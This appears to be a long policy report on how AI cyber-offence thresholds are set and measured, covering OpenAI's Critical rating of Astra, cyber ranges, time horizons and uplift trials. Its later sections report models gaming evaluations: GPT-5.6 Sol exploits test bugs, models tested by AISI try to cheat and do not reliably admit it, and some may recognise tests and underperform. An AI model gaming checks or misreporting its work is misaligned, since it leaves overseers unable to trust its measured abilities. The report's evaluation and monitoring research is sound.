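Suppose a model helps a computing student find a new flaw in a widely used file-sharing program and write a working exploit in a week. She has to correct the model's mistakes several times. An expert team without AI would have needed a month.

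Two assessors could read Amazon's threshold correctly and still disagree about whether the model has reached it. One could decide that it has, because Amazon gives undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations as an example of moderate skill, the flaw is new and valuable, and the student couldn't have found it with ordinary tools. The other could reply that a free, downloadable model would have given her most of the same help, so the extra help isn't "material", and that a model needing repeated correction hasn't automated anything.

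Amazon's threshold also moves, because it depends on a comparison with public tools. Each time someone releases a stronger downloadable model, a new model has to offer more help before the difference counts as material. A model that would cross the threshold one year could therefore fall below it the next. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models mainly with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal.

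Under Google DeepMind's wording, assessors may disagree about a model's effects rather than about the model itself. An assessor who considers one student attacking one program would probably not expect harm "at severe scale", but might if they assume that thousands of people will use the model in the same way. A hacking test can't show how many people will use it that way.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are hard to tell apart. A model is High if it can automate an entire operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical if it can carry out a novel one against "hardened" targets. A network with automated protection and no security staff, like the one in AISI's December test, could count as either kind of target. The Forum concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as best security practice, and that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift means.

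Some companies have used numbers in their thresholds, which at least narrows the disagreement. Magic's framework uses a tenfold cut in cost, and one of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish. A numerical threshold still requires a baseline, because a beginner might save far more time than an expert on the same task.

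Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no thresholds more generally and propose estimating probabilities with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked variables, such as an attacker's skill and a model's success rate, in which new evidence about one variable changes the estimated probability of others. A company could then see that it was approaching a limit. But someone would still have to choose the limit, and many of the probabilities would come from expert guesses.

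### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the most detailed public example of a company applying its own cyber thresholds. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The classification was precautionary, meaning that OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level without having established that the model had reached it. This approach lets a company act before its tests are conclusive, and if the model turns out to be below the threshold, the main drawback is some unnecessary restriction.

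OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High. If a company treats every new model as High, the label no longer distinguishes one model from another. The post also paraphrases High more broadly than the framework defines it, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework's examples are about automation. A model that helps a skilled intruder but automates little could be High under the post's description but not under the framework.

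On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, but it published no scores. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High.

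A finding of "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger duties within OpenAI. The company tightened network and tool access, strengthened protection of Astra's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, where the model takes actions with tools.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its largest planned training run until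 28 August.

### The evidence for the Critical designation

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.
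- During that second test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the exercise.
- In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack reached the computer underneath.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. It is less clear whether the evidence meets the wording of the threshold. The first route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples involve only a few. The second requires the model to carry out a novel attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal, and OpenAI did not say whether the expert-led tests worked that way. A cautious assessor could accept every result and still ask for examples in more systems. OpenAI based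 its conclusion on the whole investigation, part of which it had not published, and it had good reason not to wait for more examples.

The announcement also described Critical in plainer words, as an ability to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". The threshold itself allows no human intervention, so a model that needs one hint halfway through might fit that description without meeting the threshold.

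### The safeguards and who approved them

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every forbidden request, OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

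OpenAI had to work out many of these measures after Astra existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in OpenAI's security measures, but credited the company with a commitment to "halt further development" at Critical. In August the company halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. This fits the framework's demand for safeguards during development, but a reader might expect more from the word "halt".

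The company also decided for itself whether it had done enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, and a board committee oversees the process. Stelling and colleagues note that management can act without the advisory group and that the board can reverse management's decisions. Neither the August nor the September announcement says who made the decision on Astra.

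In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described an added safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The company now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group but does not specify when that review is mandatory.

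### Whether OpenAI changed the threshold

OpenAI judged Astra by a threshold it had written before the model existed. The two conditions for Critical in the August and September announcements match the January wording almost exactly. The company did not rewrite the definition to avoid the designation, even though Astra was its next flagship and the designation delayed parts of its development and release.

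The framework around the definition was less stable. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching thresholds mostly drafted in 2023. In November, however, The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* still explained the Critical threshold in the old terms.

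That report concerned GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. OpenAI rated it Critical and initially offered it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit specified flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1%. OpenAI has not published a score that separates High from Critical, so an outsider could not predict the rating of a model that scored 37%.

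### Should developers set the thresholds?

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they know more than anyone else and can act sooner. OpenAI could test Astra before outsiders had access to it, and introduced new controls within days of the first worrying results. The definitions in California's law, by comparison, are reviewed once a year. Developers can also revise a threshold as soon as they find that it misses an important kind of attack, without waiting for a legislature.

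Companies that can change their policies quickly can weaken them as easily as improve them. During the study by Stelling and colleagues, xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks, and some of the changes made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also allowed for competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

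The study scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company stated at what probability a severe harm would become unacceptable. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

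These scores are harsh partly because the study held a young industry to the standards of much older ones, using a scheme that one of its authors had helped devise. They also measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly. But a regulator can enforce only what a policy contains, so the low scores matter even if the companies behave well. According to the study, a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, which suggests that much of the vagueness is avoidable.

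OpenAI's handling of Astra counts against the simplest version of the self-interest argument, that companies will never find their own products dangerous. But it is one case, and a Critical rating can also benefit a company by showing security customers that its product is powerful. OpenAI might be slower to find a model dangerous if a rival were about to release a similar one.

In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The company had earlier called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

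OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits that nobody crosses until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the models that showed transformative ability in fields such as cybersecurity. He expects the next major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7.

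Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity, like training compute, can therefore miss a gain in hacking ability.

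## How evaluations measure cyber-offence capability

Training compute and perplexity are indirect measures of hacking ability. A more direct method is to give a model a hacking task, some tools and a computing budget, and check whether it succeeds. This is operationalisation, which means turning a concept into something people can observe and score. For example, "able to exploit software flaws" might become "solves at least half of these 70 exercises". The second definition is much easier to apply, but it covers only the hacking skills that the exercises test.

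Evaluators use several kinds of test, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack. AISI's tests have become more realistic since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to hacking puzzles and then to simulated networks.

### Questions and puzzles

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions about hacking, and the score is the percentage it gets right. OCCULT, a benchmark from 2025, includes multiple-choice questions on attackers' tactics. Other tests use open questions and have a second model grade the answers. These tests are quick and easy to repeat. But *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to write questions that reflect real offensive work and that a model can't answer from memory. A model may also know how a technique works and still fail to use it against a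 particular machine. A high score therefore shows only that a model was trained on text about hacking, as nearly every large model now is.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task requires the model to act. The evaluator builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The model gets a description of the task and a command line. It passes if it returns the flag, which a program can check without human judgement. Evaluators usually repeat each task several times and report the success rate.

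AISI grades its tasks by the human experience they normally require. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an apprentice task requires roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, a practitioner task three to ten, and an expert task more than ten. A fourth, easier level is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

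Solving an expert-level task doesn't make a model equivalent to a person with ten years' experience. The label describes how hard the puzzle is, and only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for historical comparisons are at expert level. A puzzle also leaves out much of what an expert does. It contains a planted weakness, so the model doesn't have to work out whether one exists, choose a target or get past anyone trying to stop it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes.

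### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

A model's score on a set of puzzles depends on which puzzles are included. If most of them involve cracking codes, a model that is good at this will look dangerous even if real attackers rarely need that skill. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed choosing tasks by working backwards from real attacks.

They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. From these they selected seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

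- phishing, which tricks people into giving up information or access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

The researchers divided each type of attack into the seven stages of a widely used model of cyberattacks, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They then looked for bottlenecks, as the Frontier Model Forum later recommended, but defined them by the resources a human attacker needs for each stage.

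The researchers estimated costs by combining data on real breaches with a survey of ten offensive-security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and the money a moderately skilled Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert checked every estimate. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

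Weaponisation, the stage in which attackers prepare their malware and exploits, was the most expensive, at 36% of the total on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%. These figures are rough because there were only thirteen cases, all ten experts worked for one company, and one case could greatly change an average. For example, including SolarWinds raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

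The researchers took 50 challenges from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Some challenges involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single machine or service, others avoiding detection, and others reaching a broader goal in a small simulated network. Experts sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty. The model could issue 30 commands per challenge and passed if the flag appeared in a command or in the output.

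The results are now dated. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers a breakthrough, though it might make them faster.

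Gemini succeeded in 40% of the tasks on evasion, or staying hidden, and only 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show the opposite pattern, with a perfect average on exploitation and 52% on evasion. Some of the difference reflects how much better models have become at exploitation, but the two sets of challenges were also different, so an evasion score can mean very different things depending on who wrote the tasks.

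The framework's method of choosing tasks is still useful because it gives a reason for testing one skill rather than another. But the framework was also meant to measure how far AI reduces the resources an attacker needs, and a success rate doesn't measure that. If a model solves 30% of malware tasks, an attacker may save weeks of work or almost none, depending on whether those tasks normally take weeks.

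### Time horizons

Converting puzzle scores into human working time can make them easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI does the same for hacking.

The calculation starts with a set of tasks and a human time for each. The model attempts them all, and evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, applied to the logarithm of the human time:

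P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which this probability is one half, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. The parameter β describes how quickly the probability falls as tasks get longer. Since the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20.

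Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each of three task lengths, and succeeds eight times on 15-minute tasks, five times on one-hour tasks and twice on four-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly if h is 60 minutes and β is 1, since the formula then simplifies to 60 / (60 + t). The 50% horizon is an hour, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes because 60 / (60 + 15) = 0.8.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on β. A second model with the same one-hour 50% horizon and a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A rule that specified only "a time horizon of one hour" would treat these two models as equal, while one that used the 80% figure would not. Which figure matters more depends on whether the attacker can safely retry.

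AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is how long the experts take, not how long the model works. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's suite, so it doesn't mean the model can do everything an expert can do in that time. AISI stresses that models struggle with some tasks people find quick and easily complete others people find hard.

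The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. When a model rarely fails, the data no longer show where its success rate would drop to 80%, so the horizon becomes largely a guess about tasks nobody has tested.

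### Real vulnerabilities

Tests that use flaws from real software are more realistic than puzzles, whose flaws are planted. Evaluators run these tests in two ways, which measure different skills.

In a reproduction test, the model receives software with a known flaw and must write a working exploit. Scoring is fairly simple because the evaluator already knows what a successful attack looks like. But the model doesn't have to find the flaw, which may be the harder part. Scores also depend a good deal on the details of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* warns that OpenAI's cyber results come from different environments with different scoring rules, so they aren't interchangeable. A law requiring developers to report models that score "above 50% on an exploit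 test" would cover Astra or miss it depending on which test the developer picked.

In a discovery test, the model also has to find the flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real systems, which Irregular groups by expected difficulty. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Finding flaws in real systems is closer than any puzzle to what worries regulators, because an attacker can use a new flaw in real software against everyone who runs it.

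Discovery is also harder to score. An expert has to check that a previously unknown flaw reported by a model is real and judge how serious it is. If a model reports nothing, the software may have no flaw that can be found. One solution is to count how many known flaws a model misses. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, did this for Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

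Neither kind of test covers the rest of the attack, such as getting the exploit to the target and moving through the network unnoticed.

### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges are meant to cover more of the attack by simulating a network of machines, services and weaknesses in which a model can safely attempt multiple steps. The company network that Mythos Preview attacked in April is a range called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Experts planted the chain of 32 steps, which represents about 20 hours of human work, and AISI groups the steps into nine milestones.

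The attack begins after the intruder has gained access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside. Each attempt ends when the model completes the attack chain or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal that it is making progress. AISI scores both the number of steps completed and the number of full completions.

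The average number of steps and the number of completions can give different impressions. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten attempts. Those three completions account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The average makes Mythos Preview look moderately better, although it was the first model to finish at all.

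AISI has since tested newer models and built harder ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the better-protected company network from the December test.

| Model | Date of AISI's report | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
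| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains that the figures for GPT-6 Astra exclude one attempt cut short by an infrastructure fault. Each model had only about ten attempts, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between succeeding in none of the attempts and succeeding in all of them is too large to be.

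A later version of the same model achieved six completions, up from three. A rule that requires testing a model only once, under its product name, could miss an improvement of that size.

The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so whether it could take over a simulated company network depended on the range used to test it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model it had tested, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so many attackers could afford repeated attempts. In August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks were no longer confined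 to a few closed models.

Zero Energy has separate domains for general business, administration and research. Protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Help Net Security reports that AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

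This is much better evidence of independent attack ability than The Last Ones, where experts had built in a route through the network. The range still differs from most company networks. It has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. Some of these differences make the simulation easier than a real attack and some make it harder. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

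It can also be hard to tell why a model fails on a range. The earlier version of Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly reached the industrial part, so its failure is very little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI adds that a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may just be bad at sticking to a long plan. The distinction matters because better supporting software, or a person who reminds the model of the plan, could quickly fix the second problem.

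Other groups have built ranges that differ from AISI's. Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses attack trees, diagrams that show which steps depend on which others, so a model can take different routes to the same goal. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is a range that anyone can use, and part of it tests models against defences. In June, *AgentCyberRange* reported that models could exploit real flaws in websites and make progress through company-like networks. But results varied widely between attempts, and models struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in and left signs that defenders could have noticed.

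### People with and without AI

All of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, but many thresholds in developers' policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, are about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

To measure uplift, researchers recruit participants of similar skill, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same hacking tasks. If 10 of 50 beginners succeed without the model and 25 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. Researchers could also compare how long participants took. As with Amazon's threshold, the result depends on which public tools the group without the model may use.

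Such trials use realistic users, but those users don't have a real attacker's motives. Volunteers work for a few hours or days in a safe environment, while a criminal gang may spend months on a target. Trials are also slow, and a better model may come out before they finish. Meta's CyberSecEval 3, from 2024, included a study of people hacking with a model's help, but most of the prominent results of 2026 come from models working alone. AISI did not measure how much the models in its Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

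The closest evidence comes from weaker study designs. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans did, but humans were far ahead on the final, multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The contest compared AI with people, so it can't show what people achieve with AI, and its results are now old. Anthropic's engineers used a model to get a working exploit overnight, but Anthropic reported no comparison group.

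RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that the technical barrier for beginners is falling quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write and run scripts on request, and a chatbot can help a beginner install it. RAND's researchers also saw one model build on another's progress in a system, which saved time and money. They want evaluations to include active defenders.

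Success in autonomous tests is some evidence of uplift. If a model can take over a network after a one-sentence instruction, a beginner who can get past its safeguards needs to contribute little more than that sentence. But a low autonomous score is poor evidence that a model offers little uplift, because a model that fails alone may still be very useful to an expert who can correct its mistakes.

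### From a score to a threshold

None of these tests can establish by itself that a model is dangerous enough to regulate. Connecting a score to real-world harm requires several judgements, and a better test wouldn't remove the need for them.

A test may not match the wording of the threshold it is used to assess. Zero Energy seems to match the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about novel attacks, since AISI gave the models only a goal and they found their own route. Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. But that threshold requires an attack from start to finish, and a strict reader could say that the test covered only part of an attack because of the mistake in the set-up.

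Officials also have to judge how well success in the test carries over to real networks. Haigh called it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, but he didn't say how large a share. To estimate it, officials would need to know how many companies install updates late, how many have staff watching for intruders, and how often those staff would notice an attack in time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is a reasonable description of the models, because better tools or a larger budget could raise their performance, but their success rate against real companies could still be lower than in the test.

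The regulator then has to estimate how many people would attack, how much damage they would do, and how much of it would have happened anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers use a model against 10,000 company networks in a year, and that each success causes $2 million in damage. At Zero Energy's typical cost of $168 per attempt, the attacks would cost about $1.7 million. If 5% of attempts succeed, the damage is $1 billion. If 0.5% succeed, it is $100 million. And if 400 of the 500 successful attacks in the worse case would have happened without the model, the model added only $200 million of the $1 billion. A model with a perfect score on the range could produce any of these three totals.

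Analysts can narrow these estimates. Google DeepMind's cost survey is one way to judge which attacks AI would make affordable, and Rodriguez and colleagues also list forecasting studies of how AI will change the cost and frequency of attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for scoring whole operations instead of single tasks, which would at least make the starting point more relevant. But the uncertainty about attackers and defences will remain large, so regulators will have to set any threshold without resolving it.

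OpenAI acted on a finding of "cannot rule out", accepting the risk of restricting Astra unnecessarily so that it would not miss a danger. Which mistake is worse depends on how much a delay harms legitimate users, including defenders who want to use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and on how much damage an early release could do.

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide how much expected harm is too much. California chose $1 billion, but that figure applies to a single incident rather than a year of attacks, and nobody has published a test score that corresponds to it.

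## Why measurements of the same model disagree

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours. All three estimates came from the same attempts and differed only in how METR counted those in which the model had cheated. The tasks were general software work, but hacking tests have the same problem and several others. A legal threshold stated only as a score therefore means little unless the law also specifies a protocol, the full set of rules for running and scoring the test.

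### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. Excluding them instead removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate that excludes them is especially rough.

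| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval shows which true values are reasonably compatible with the results. It can be wide even when cheating isn't the main problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

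A law with a 40-hour threshold would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule but cover it under the other two. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours would put it far ahead.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was a sensible way to reach a judgement, but a law with a numerical cut-off would not have allowed it.

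### Cheating, leaked answers and test awareness

Cheating also occurs in hacking tests. Hamin and Edelman, of the US testing centre CAISI, searched the centre's old test records and found that cheating had produced a pass in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% of attempts at an internal exploit test. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

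In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it tested had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI ran 475 tests per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI's rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counts out-of-scope actions and CAISI counted only the passes that cheating produced. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule can report different scores if one monitors the model more closely.

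Counting cheating as failure in a hacking test could hide offensive ability, because getting around a system's restrictions may be the ability that worries the regulator. The rule makes more sense for a programming test, where a model that takes a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown that it can write the program. In a hacking test, an evaluator could record shortcuts separately and ask an expert whether they required offensive skill.

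A model may also have seen the answers in training, since people publish solutions to many hacking puzzles online. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench reduced this risk by using 20 newer flaws, and private test items can also help. But 20 is a small sample, and scores on the new version can't be compared directly with those on the old one.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not estimate how much this changed its results. A model that recognised a test could behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately do worse and appear less capable. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses, but warns that a model can be aware without mentioning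 it. Measuring this unstated awareness is still an open research problem, so a protocol can't yet correct a score for it.

### Computing budget, tools and repeated attempts

Models can also fail because the evaluator stops them too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

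Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a regulator cares about most.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular described how the token budget could affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens might succeed in 30% with 50 million. If the law's cut-off were 20%, the budget alone would decide whether the law applied. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings,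 so each would add about 5.4 points in this example. One more doubling, to 100 million tokens, would raise the success rate to about 35%.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A regulator who always uses the same small budget could therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

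An attacker could realistically use a large token budget. In AISI's study of its simulated networks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the user. On AISI's smaller hacking tasks, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

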